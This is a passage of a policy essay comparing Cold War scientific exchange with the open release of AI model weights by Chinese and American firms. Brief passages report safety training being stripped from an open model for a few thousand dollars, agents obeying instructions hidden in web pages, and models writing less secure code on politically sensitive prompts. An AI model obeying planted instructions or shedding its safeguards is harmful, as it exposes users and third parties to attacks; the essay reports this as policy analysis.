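The exchanges were more guarded than critics suggested. Since the mid-1950s an interagency committee called COMEX had screened the study plans of visitors from communist countries before they arrived and advised the State Department. It formally reviewed about 7 percent of the plans it screened, and found a significant risk in about a third of those (roughly 2 percent of all plans) and some concern in perhaps half. The usual remedy was to change the visitor's programme or itinerary and let the visit go ahead.

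The system was weakest for visits the government did not fund. Universities and private foundations could invite whom they liked, and COMEX then depended on the hosts to enforce any limits. Some professors did not bother to report on their visitors even when a government contract required it. Some intelligence officers did not understand research. They counted long hours in the library as suspicious, and Deutch and colleagues remarked that by this standard most American researchers would be suspects on their own campuses.

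The panel was cautious about its evidence. To prove a loss, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory, through some channel, to a Soviet institute and into a particular weapon, which is difficult even inside one country. The committee that collected such cases had received its orders only in late 1981, and the intelligence agencies had concentrated on the larger leaks, so they could have missed small ones. The agencies also saw a clear trend towards Soviet interest in universities, where research was moving closer to military use. The panel declined to forecast how much the leak would grow. I read its finding as good evidence that university exchange had not caused a great loss by 1982, but weaker evidence that the loss was small.

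### Four tests for restricting research

The panel proposed that the government not restrict university research unless it involved a technology that met all four of its tests. The field had to be moving fast, with a short time from basic science to application. The technology had to have identifiable direct military uses, or have both military and civilian uses and involve production methods. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source of the knowledge, or the only other sources had to be friendly countries that guarded it equally well.

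If research met all four criteria and would soon lead to a military product, the panel thought the government should consider classifying it. For the few cases in between, it suggested mild limits. The government could bar citizens of particular countries from a project, or ask to see a manuscript 60 days before publication and propose changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. For everything else, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy. Secrecy would slow American laboratories too, and the Soviet Union had many other ways to get what it wanted.

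### The critics' case

The critics got better evidence in September 1985, when the Office of the Secretary of Defense released *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. The report named no agency as its author, but the CIA almost certainly wrote it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told a correspondent in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the graphics and style might look familiar. The report drew on the Soviet government's own records of what its military industries had requested, what they had received and how much they thought it had saved them.

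Each year Soviet collectors brought home 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents, roughly 90 percent of them unclassified. The number of American universities they targeted grew from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Most of what Soviet military planners wanted from these universities was applied engineering, which undercut the idea that campuses held only basic science.

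Yet the records mostly supported the panel's ranking of the leaks. Soviet academic and scientific agencies accounted for about 20 percent of the fully satisfied collection requests, but only about 5 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant. The intelligence services and their East European partners supplied about 90 percent of those acquisitions. These shares are based on who did the collecting, so they somewhat understate how much was collected through academic channels. KGB officers sometimes travelled as exchange scholars, and the KGB and its military counterpart collected at open conferences.

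The report's figures allow a rough comparison. Soviet officials estimated that material from a handful of scientific conferences, chiefly on radar and optics, had saved about 100 person-years of research. Documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar alone probably saved more than 1,000. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to make themselves look useful, but they had the same motive in both cases.

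Publication did some harm to the United States in aerospace. Unclassified documents from NASA and its contractors were the Soviet Union's most important source of unclassified material in that field, and they saved it years of work on a space shuttle much like the American one. The benefit to Moscow is less clear, since the Soviet shuttle flew only once, in 1988, without a crew, before the programme ended. Alexander (1982), in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND study for the Corson panel, reports a common complaint among Soviet engineers that orders to copy a foreign device delayed their own work by almost as many years as the copying took. Alexander warns that engineers who compare badly with foreigners have a motive to make this complaint.

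Tsypkin's paper for Heritage illustrated the danger with individual Soviet researchers. Sergei Gubin, from a Moscow institute known for training weapons specialists, spent 1976–77 at the University of Michigan under a professor who advised the US Navy on fuel-air explosives. Gubin studied these weapons, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it, and continued working on them after he returned. Kirill Rozhdestvenskiy of the Leningrad Shipbuilding Institute visited Michigan in 1979 and 1980 to study craft that skim just above the water on a cushion of air beneath their wings. Talis Bachman, a psychologist from Estonia, went to Vanderbilt University to study how people work with machines, and attended a Pentagon-funded demonstration relevant to cockpit displays.

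Gubin's case is the most troubling, because a Soviet laboratory could not have got the professor's unpublished experience from journals. The other two cases are weaker evidence of a loss. The Soviet Union already led the world in low-skimming craft and had flown a giant one in 1966, so Michigan may have learned as much as its visitor did. Nobody has shown that Bachman's visit improved any Soviet cockpit. Tsypkin also cited the institutions that sent the visitors as evidence. The Moscow Institute of Engineering Physics alone had sent eleven scientists over a decade. This shows what the Soviet government wanted from the exchanges, but not how much it got.

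Tsypkin's better argument was that American scientists discussed their work freely and Soviet scientists could not. Under a 1983 Soviet law on "workplace secrets", anyone who passed professional information to a foreigner without permission faced up to eight years of hard labour, so a prudent Soviet visitor listened and said little. Tsypkin wanted to admit Soviet scientists only in proportion to the number of American specialists on current Soviet politics who could work unhindered in the Soviet Union. This was also a form of parity, but it matched two different kinds of access in the hope of making the exchange fair.

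There is a little evidence that a stricter visa policy helped the United States get more from the exchanges. After Washington became more selective about visas in the early 1980s, the American organisers persuaded Moscow to accept more students of contemporary Soviet affairs, which it had resisted for years. Tsypkin reports this but says only that the stricter policy may have been the reason.

### Reagan's directive on basic research

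On September 21, 1985, the same month as the report on Soviet collecting, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. Otherwise it could not restrict the work or its publication, except as provided by statute.

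The directive favored openness even more than the panel had, because it left out the panel's in-between cases. A professor would know before starting a project whether it was secret. The critics got more careful screening of visitors, and the universities got a clear rule about publication. Later administrations kept the directive.

National Security Decision Directive 189 would not protect the publication of most model weights. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. A company's flagship model is a product of industrial development. A university's paper about a training method fits the definition of fundamental research much better, even though the paper may teach a rival laboratory more.

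### Fusion and stealth

Two of the most valuable things to cross between the blocs came from the Soviet side, and neither came from a visiting student.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each tried to control it with magnetic fields and kept the work secret. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, surprised British scientists at Harwell, their atomic research centre, with a lecture on Soviet fusion experiments. By Alexander's account, once scientists from India, Britain and the Soviet Union had revealed what they knew, the United States could no longer control the subject and stood to gain from working with others. It declassified its research in 1958, and that September scientists from both blocs described their machines at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

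For ten years Western laboratories mostly pursued their own designs. Then, in August 1968, Lev Artsimovich's team from Moscow reported that a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak had heated a thin gas to about ten million degrees and held it much longer than Western machines could. Many Americans doubted the temperature. At Artsimovich's invitation, a team from Britain's Culham laboratory took its own lasers to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed it. Princeton converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak within about a year. Most large fusion experiments since then have been tokamaks, including ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. ITER grew out of the joint project that Reagan and Gorbachev discussed at Geneva, a project Tsypkin had listed among the threats to American security.

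The West gained a better design and probably saved years. The Soviet Union gained recognition and, later, partners, and it lost no military advantage. In 1967, however, openness had still brought the West little, so judging it by its results at a fixed date can mislead. Both blocs had also opened their files, so the openness was not one-sided.

The Soviet Union lost by publishing research that helped the United States build stealth aircraft. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, published a short book on how radio waves scatter from the edges of objects (diffraction). The Soviet authorities allowed it, apparently because they saw no military use for it. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and a few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the aircraft maker Lockheed, read the translation. Engineers could already estimate the radar reflection from a flat surface, and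 Ufimtsev's equations helped them with the edges, which had been hard to calculate. Overholser's team could then write a program that added up the reflections from an aircraft built of flat panels, and look for a shape that reflected very little. Lockheed flew a prototype in 1977. The F-117 that followed bombed Baghdad in 1991, through air defences that Iraq had bought largely from the Soviet Union and France.

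In his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994), Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that developed stealth aircraft, called Pyotr Ufimtsev's Soviet book on diffraction a "Rosetta Stone" for stealth. This is somewhat overstated, since the American mathematician Joseph Keller had developed his own theory of edge diffraction by 1962, and Lockheed might have managed without Ufimtsev, perhaps later or with more trial and error. Soviet engineers had the book earlier and in their own language, but the United States benefited more from it because it had faster computers and an air force that badly wanted to hide from Soviet radar.

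Counting visitors and quotas would have missed both cases. Most scientific exchange probably did neither country much good or harm, but a few items mattered enormously, and nobody could have identified them in advance. This is a reason to doubt both the critics, who were confident they could spot the dangerous visits, and the defenders, who were confident the losses were small.

### Papers take years, weights take days

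The Corson panel was calm about open science because it doubted that the Soviet Union could soon turn a flow of basic knowledge into weapons, and it thought Moscow could get the long-term benefits from other countries anyway. Ufimtsev's book took fifteen years to lead to an aircraft, but anyone with the necessary computers can use a model's weights within days of downloading them.

Alexander sorted scientific information into theory, knowledge of who is working on what, practical know-how, and equipment. Model weights belong with the equipment. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the equipment Moscow bought or stole was of more immediate use to the Soviet military than the know-how. So the very small share of losses that came through scientific exchange is weak evidence of what a rival could gain from a published model. It is better evidence about published papers and about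 the engineers and students who move between American and Chinese laboratories.

The panel's four tests carry over to AI more easily. They are sensible questions to ask about a flagship model, and the answers depend on which country publishes it.

| The panel's test | An American flagship, with China as the rival | A Chinese flagship, with the United States as the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Is the path from research to use short? | Yes | Yes |
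| Does it have direct military uses? | Yes, if it is good at hacking | Yes, if it is good at hacking |
| Would the rival soon gain a significant military benefit? | Probably, for some months | Probably little, as stronger American models exist |
| Is there no other source? | True until open models catch up | False for the United States, which has its own |

An American flagship model with strong hacking skills could pass all four tests, but only until open models match it, which takes about half a year. An American model weaker than the best Chinese open model would fail the last test on the day of its release. A Chinese flagship fails the last two tests when the rival is the American government, though a Chinese official worried about other countries would have to repeat the tests for each one.

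Screening would also work differently. COMEX could shorten a visit or steer a visitor away from one laboratory, but nobody can recall published weights, so any check has to come before release. Weights are easier to assess than papers, however. No censor in 1962 could reasonably have foreseen the F-117, whereas testers can measure within weeks how well a model writes attacks on software. They will still miss some uses, because people go on adapting a model after it is published.

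An exchange student learned the language, made friends and came home knowing how the other society worked. A country that publishes a model learns nothing comparable about the people who download it, but its rival learns a lot about the publisher. American visitors needed years to form a realistic view of Soviet science, whereas the British and American institutes could test Kimi K3 within weeks of its launch and see how far behind it was. Washington gets this information about China's best models for free. Beijing can question American models through their hosted services, but it cannot inspect their internals, and it never sees the ones that American laboratories keep for themselves.

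## What China's open releases have brought it and cost it

The fourth premise is that the releasing state's other gains do not make up for what it loses by releasing its models. China is the best test, because its firms have published their flagship models for almost two years while the leading American firms have kept theirs private. Supporters of open release say that it wins users abroad, influence over technical standards, goodwill, talented staff, free improvements by outsiders and pressure on American prices. The evidence that it has won users is good, but the evidence for the other benefits ranges from fair to very thin.

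### Counting the users

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, Luong reports. The two House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese models found that these made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading public repository over the past year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen family alone has passed a billion downloads, as Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), three Indian policy researchers, note in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*

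Download counts are a poor guide to how much a model is used, because they measure requests for files. Automated systems often fetch the same model each time they rebuild a piece of software, so one test server can add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve millions of customers adds only one.

Counts of derivatives, the modified versions that developers upload, have similar problems. Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives by the end of 2025 and more than 200,000 by July 2026. These counts usually include copies merely compressed to save memory, and they leave out derivatives that companies keep private, such as Cursor's Composer 2.

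Usage shares are a more relevant measure. OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many different models, analysed 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and found that Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in the best weeks of late 2025, with an average of about 13 percent over the year. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, gives what looks like the same rise as a share of "global AI workloads". That would be a much broader claim, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models, and its records omit people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from an American laboratory. They also omit people who run Chinese models on their own machines.

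A rough estimate by Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, implies that 16 to 24 percent of American start-ups use Chinese base models. He later explained that he meant 80 percent of the start-ups that use open models, which he put at 20 to 30 percent of start-ups. Luong, like others, cites the estimate as 80 percent of all American start-ups.

Airbnb told the committees that its customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash said it had used 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. The committees picked these companies as illustrations, so their answers can't show how common such use is. Taken together, the figures suggest that Chinese models lead among open models but have a much smaller share of all AI use.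 This is still a large gain in a short time, since few foreigners used any Chinese model in 2023.

### What the users have been worth

Wide use could let Chinese firms set technical standards that others have to follow. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising the mixture-of-experts design in large open models and with helping to spread step-by-step reasoning. Both ideas came from elsewhere, and rivals who copied DeepSeek's version owed it nothing. The attempt to set standards in hardware has been more deliberate. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 in an obscure number format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek's next major model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. Yet Sharma, a law professor who worries about this strategy, accepts that moving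 a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days. Chinese firms also follow American standards. DeepSeek's paid service accepts requests in OpenAI's format so that customers can switch without rewriting their programs.

Goodwill is harder to measure, and the open releases are only one possible cause of it. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping announced a 29-country AI cooperation body and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Governments may value the training and finance more than the model weights. Malaysia launched a national AI service in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. In Washington, the releases have made China less popular. Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and after Kimi K3 the Treasury secretary said sanctions were "on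 the table".

Luong argues that a popular open model helps a new company to hire, raise money and find customers. Her example is the Shanghai firm MiniMax, whose shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. But MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps, so investors had other reasons to buy. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that contributing to open source "earns us respect", which probably helps with recruiting. Nobody has published a count of engineers who joined or stayed because of a release.

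There is better evidence that outsiders respond to a release by doing more research. Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) compared weekly activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, between about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model papers and about 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects. The researchers' activity rose after the release. Habibi is rightly cautious about the cause, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT three months before the Llama release and GPT-4 three weeks after it. The result also doesn't show that Meta benefited. By October 2025 several Chinese laboratories' models had displaced Meta's on a leading public ranking, and some Chinese developers had learned their skills using Llama.

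Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, doesn't expect much technical help from outsiders. He said in August 2025 that publishing weights does not improve the base model but can bring in customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of it. The more useful exchange seems to happen among the Chinese firms. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, compares them to a study group in which each builds on the others' releases. ByteDance, for instance, built a video-captioning model from one of Alibaba's, and by late 2025 ByteDance's model was the most downloaded large model on Hugging Face. China would get this benefit even if no foreigner downloaded its models, but foreigners get access because open release is the easiest way for Chinese firms to share with one another.

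Luong thinks China's biggest gain will come from its factories. Cheap open models let manufacturers use AI widely, which produces industrial data that can't be collected from the web and that then improve the models. Her evidence so far is modest. Cameras in one Guangdong factory helped cut equipment repairs by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. This gain, too, would come from releasing models inside China.

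China's open releases should affect its rival most directly through prices. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20. A rival that has to charge less has less money for its next model, and Kotasthane and colleagues think this may be part of the Chinese strategy. They also find that American laboratories still have real pricing power, because businesses keep paying extra for the newest closed models. Lower prices both hurt and help the United States, since the money OpenAI loses when Airbnb runs Qwen is money that Airbnb, another American company, saves.

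### Why a company gives away its best product

In March 2024, before Moonshot published any major model, Yang said that open-sourcing a leading model would probably be irrational, and that laggards might do it to stir things up. Habibi's figures fit this view. Among 86 language models, those that scored ten points higher than the best open model on a general test (out of 100) were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. A company with a clear lead can sell access to its model, while a company a few months behind gives up less by publishing because most customers would choose a better model at the same price.

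Chinese companies also release their models openly because many foreign businesses won't send their data to a server in China. Z.ai's product director, Zixuan Li, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models", as Lawfare reported. Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. If Alibaba had offered only a hosted version, Airbnb might well not have used it, so the free copy cost Alibaba little revenue.

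A shortage of computing power may also push Chinese firms towards release, though its importance is disputed. Training takes a fixed pool of chips for some weeks or months, but serving the finished model takes more chips with every new user, and American export controls make those hard to buy. A firm that publishes its weights lets others run the model on their own chips. Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth. They point to idle capacity in Chinese data centres, and to Alibaba, which has more chips than any other Chinese developer and publishes the most models. They add that Meta published Llama without a shortage.

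That evidence shows that a shortage of computing capacity can't be the only reason Chinese companies release their models openly, but it could still matter. Alibaba's reasons may differ from those of Moonshot, which ran out of capacity in July 2026. The idle data centres are of little use to Moonshot if they are in remote provinces or hold the wrong chips. The shortage is probably a strong motive for a start-up with a popular model.

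Alibaba hopes to earn back the money it spends on its open Qwen models through cloud computing. Its cloud revenue grew by 34 percent in the year to the September quarter of 2025, although its accounts do not show how much of that came from people running Qwen. Start-ups without a cloud business can't do this, and Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that the business models behind Chinese open releases will last.

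### The bill

Estimates of what a release costs vary widely because people count different things. DeepSeek told *Nature* that training R1 cost $294,000, but that covers only the reasoning training. The final training run for V3, the base model, had cost about $5.6 million, and neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate the cost of training a frontier open model in 2026 at around $200 million.

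A developer that releases a model openly gives up part of the income from it, because other companies can sell access to the same model and compete with the developer on price. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. The public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only when an independent developer identified it.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with subsidised computing and money from state funds and state-owned shareholders. Provincial governments also offer vouchers for 20 to 50 percent of the cloud cost of training. Public money and household savings that could have gone elsewhere therefore cover much of the loss on China's free models, and that money has to be subtracted from China's gains.

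China's open releases have also reduced its lead over countries such as France and India, whose developers gain much more from them than the strongest American laboratories do. Those laboratories get little more than a look at a competitor's work. But few people in Beijing would call the countries that are catching up China's main rivals.

Some developers have begun to recover the money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large products only to credit the model. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot's income from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release. Moonshot also had two weeks to charge for access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. The committees' conclusion that a "monetization phase has begun" is true of Moonshot, but DeepSeek and Z.ai have published recent models under licences with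 almost no conditions. Restrictions on large users are not unique to Chinese developers. Meta's Llama licence has long required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to start limiting foreign access to its models around late 2028. They think Beijing would first need the industry to shrink to a few firms it can coordinate, foreign users to become tied to Chinese cloud services, and other countries' open models to become good enough that further Chinese releases add little pressure on American prices. The date is a guess about politics, and limits could come sooner, since Beijing is already considering export rules for AI models. Early limits would show that some Chinese officials think the costs of openness are rising faster than its gains.

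On present evidence, the fourth premise fails for China. The releases gave the strongest American laboratories little, so China had little to make up for, and Chinese firms gained foreign users they would have struggled to reach otherwise. But investors and the state have paid for these gains so far, and nobody knows whether users will stay when the terms become stricter.

### Does adoption create dependence?

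The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later set aside $1.9 billion to remove it. Approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, Congress had to find another $3 billion, and six years later the work is unfinished. The chairmen see the same pattern with drones from the Chinese maker DJI, and fear that AI will be worse because a model can spread unseen when anyone can adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product.

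The supplier of a network switch can stop sending spare parts and software updates, and its critics feared that it might shut the switch down. The comparison fails in one important respect, because Alibaba can't shut down a copy of Qwen on an American server. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) makes a similar point about licence changes, which apply to newer versions and don't affect the copies companies already use. Any dependence would therefore have to come from something other than control over existing copies.

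China's leverage could come from the difficulty of switching to other models. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model, which it had embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. This is the best published evidence on the question, and it mostly counts against the chairmen's position. DoorDash had reason to play down its reliance on China in front of Congress, but the six-month figure suggests that it was not simply saying what the committees hoped to hear. A six-month replacement is a nuisance for a delivery company, but it is much shorter than the removal of Huawei's equipment, which rural carriers are still working on after six years.

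Sharma defends the comparison with Huawei, but applies it to the products and services around a model rather than to the model file. A ministry that adopts DeepSeek may buy Huawei chips to run it, rent a Chinese cloud, and send its engineers on Chinese courses. Huawei has promised courses for 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. Users also want the next model, which the developer may not publish. Sharma concludes that power comes from being the supplier everyone must return to. She calls today's dependence shallow, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet locked in.

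One of her own examples shows how a customer can regain bargaining power. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit to build a national phone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. The second supplier gave it some leverage again, even though both were Chinese. Users of open models already have several suppliers. Singapore's SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages come in versions built on Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen. Beijing could still order all the Chinese suppliers to stop at the same time, which would be much easier with five firms than with hundreds.

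How much that would hurt depends on how soon somebody else filled the gap, a period Kotasthane and colleagues call the compensation delay. If other countries' open models caught up within months, China would lose its users and gain nothing from restriction. If they took 12 to 18 months, China would have real bargaining power during that time, especially over developing countries. The gap currently looks wide, as the best American open model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. But American laboratories already have stronger closed models and could fill much of the gap as soon as they released one openly, so the length of the delay depends mainly on whether they would be willing to do so.

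A model can also carry its maker's influence without creating dependence. The committees cite research finding that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a subject that is politically sensitive in China. The American security company CrowdStrike reported such an effect in DeepSeek's R1 in November 2025. The effect may be an unintended result of training. Either way, it would be hard to spot, and it could persist in products whose buyers don't know which model they are built on. This risk is a good reason to want products to disclose their base models. It would not grow if China stopped releasing models, since the copies already in use would behave as before.

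The committees also found that the Chinese military wants the same models. A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Some American companies use the same model families, but we can infer little about dependence from that. The army would have had access to Chinese models even if their developers had not published them.

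### Harms that a fairer exchange would not remove

Some harms from China's releases affect everyone, China included, and would remain if American firms published just as much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 intelligence leaders from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Over a few days in late September and early October that year, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model.

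The South Korean case shows that criminals or hostile states can use open models against well-defended targets, but not that the banks would have been safe without them. The attack also depended on the tool, which an attacker could have connected to another open model, or perhaps to a hosted one under a false name. An investigator would need to rerun the attack with different models to find out how much DeepSeek added.

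Researchers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the rate at which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Open models can also expose the people who adopt them to attacks. CNAS (2026) reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page. Chinese companies also run these models and face the same attackers.

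Bostrom worried that openness would tighten the race, which would leave a leading laboratory less time to test its models. A laboratory whose nearest competitor is ten months behind can spend several months testing a new model and still be first. When open models trail by four to seven months, a delay of half a year may use up the whole lead. The followers need not do any testing of their own, since they can build on whatever anyone publishes. If two countries each published their best models at once, neither would have a lead to use for testing. But published weights also let independent researchers examine a model's internals, which they can't do through an app, and they find faults that the developer would have missed. It is unknown which effect is larger, and the answer probably changes as models grow more capable.

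### Giving defenders a head start

One response to misuse is to give defenders a new AI model first, so they can find and repair the holes in their software before everybody else gets the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this idea. A laboratory chooses how long to keep a new AI model from attackers, and then a defender and an attacker race over the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks.

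Each step has a probability κ of succeeding in a given week, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the whole race takes the sum of these averages. Landolt and colleagues estimated the probabilities for several AI models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker has a weekly probability of 0.31 of finding a flaw and then 0.26 of turning it into an attack, so the race takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks on average. The same calculation gives the other times in this table, where the older model is Claude Opus 4.6.

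| Who has the new model | Attacker has a working attack after | Defender ships a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When everybody gets the new model, attackers and defenders both speed up, and the attacker's advantage grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. When only defenders have it, they finish first. Protection therefore depends on the gap between the two sides, not on how good the shared model is. The full version of the model also lets attackers study a released fix to work out the flaw it repairs. With two flaws, the best policy was to give defenders exclusive access to the new model for 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

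The ordering is more believable than the exact numbers. Landolt and colleagues got their probabilities from five security experts simulated by a single AI model, GPT-5.1, so the estimates are likely to share the same mistakes. The researchers also assume that the attacker cannot get a comparable tool elsewhere until the window closes, but in reality a rival may publish one before then. Still, the recommended 24 weeks are about five and a half months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out five months after Mythos Preview. If that interval is typical, defenders of American software have no more than roughly the recommended time.

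Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could also give defenders hosted access for some months first. Moonshot's two-week delay in publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not have the same effect, because anyone, including attackers, could pay to use the model during those weeks.

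### What the United States loses and keeps by releasing less

Americans who want more open models begin their argument with customers' choices. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House committees found that cost, ease of customising and strong performance were driving companies to Chinese models. They also said they had examined whether American companies must choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. Luong adds that the United States could have the best laboratories and still lose the world's users, and with them the ability to set technical norms. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery, a security expert at a Washington think tank, who expects companies to go on ignoring security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, warnings about Chinese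 models will have little effect until there is a cheap American one.

Sharma thinks the loss is greatest abroad. Governments that want AI they control can get it from China, while the United States mostly sells access to closed models, which creates the dependence those governments are trying to avoid. NVIDIA comes closest to competing because it sells chips and so benefits when anyone runs more AI. In July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them sell chips or cloud services to the people who run such models, or save money by using them. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, makes a similar case in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), which quotes Chinese industry experts who say that American curbs would raise costs for American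 companies and consumers. These experts also have an obvious interest, but they are probably right about costs.

The argument for keeping the best American models closed is that publishing them would immediately and permanently give up the lead American laboratories still hold over China, which is widest in the hardest hacking skills. Closed release lets a developer decide who gets a dangerous ability first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Sales of access also pay for the next model. Habibi's finding about leads suggests that American companies will keep their best models private without government orders, for the same commercial reasons that made Yang call publishing a leading model irrational.

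Much of the disagreement over open release disappears if the model is not a flagship. If an American firm published a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese laboratories would gain almost nothing and criminals would gain little, because they can already download that one. American companies and foreign governments would have an alternative to Chinese models, and if Beijing ever stopped its firms from publishing, they could make up for the loss quickly. The American firm would lose some sales of its cheaper products, which is probably why the strongest American laboratories have published only smaller models.

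In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promotion seems unlikely to achieve much while the best American open model ranks tenth, and a better one would need funding. The money the United States has committed to removing Chinese network equipment would pay for about 25 training runs at around $200 million each. The full cost would be higher, because final training runs account for only a minority of laboratories' spending on research computing, and a model that is not replaced within a year soon loses its users to a newer one.

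## Reciprocity mechanisms that have been tried, and which worked

A state that shares more than its rival can restrict its sharing, carry on as before, or try to make the rival open up. The last option needs a reciprocity mechanism, a rule or arrangement that makes one side's openness depend on the other's. Governments have written many of these for science and technology, and health officials and programmers have written a few more. To judge one, it helps to know what the two sides exchanged, how anyone noticed when one side shared too little, what the other side could withhold in response, and what the less open side did next. For several well-known rules, there is no good evidence of how the less open side responded.

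### Chip designs

In the early 1980s, computer chips were easy to copy. Manufacturers build a chip in layers, shaping each one by shining light through a patterned mask, so a competitor could strip a finished chip and photograph every pattern. Patents and copyright gave designers little protection. On November 8, 1984, the United States enacted the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, which gave them a new ten-year right to stop others from copying a registered set of masks.

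The United States protected foreign chip designs only on certain conditions, which officials and companies described at the Senate Judiciary Committee's 1987 hearing, *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry*. A country's designers could get permanent protection if their government joined a suitable treaty with the United States, or if the president found that their country protected American designs as well as it protected its own, or on substantially the same basis as American law. Hardly any country had such a law yet, so Congress added a temporary route. The Secretary of Commerce could protect a country's designers at once if their government was making good-faith efforts and reasonable progress towards a law, if its companies weren't copying chips, and if the order would serve the purposes of the American act. The secretary's power would expire after three years.

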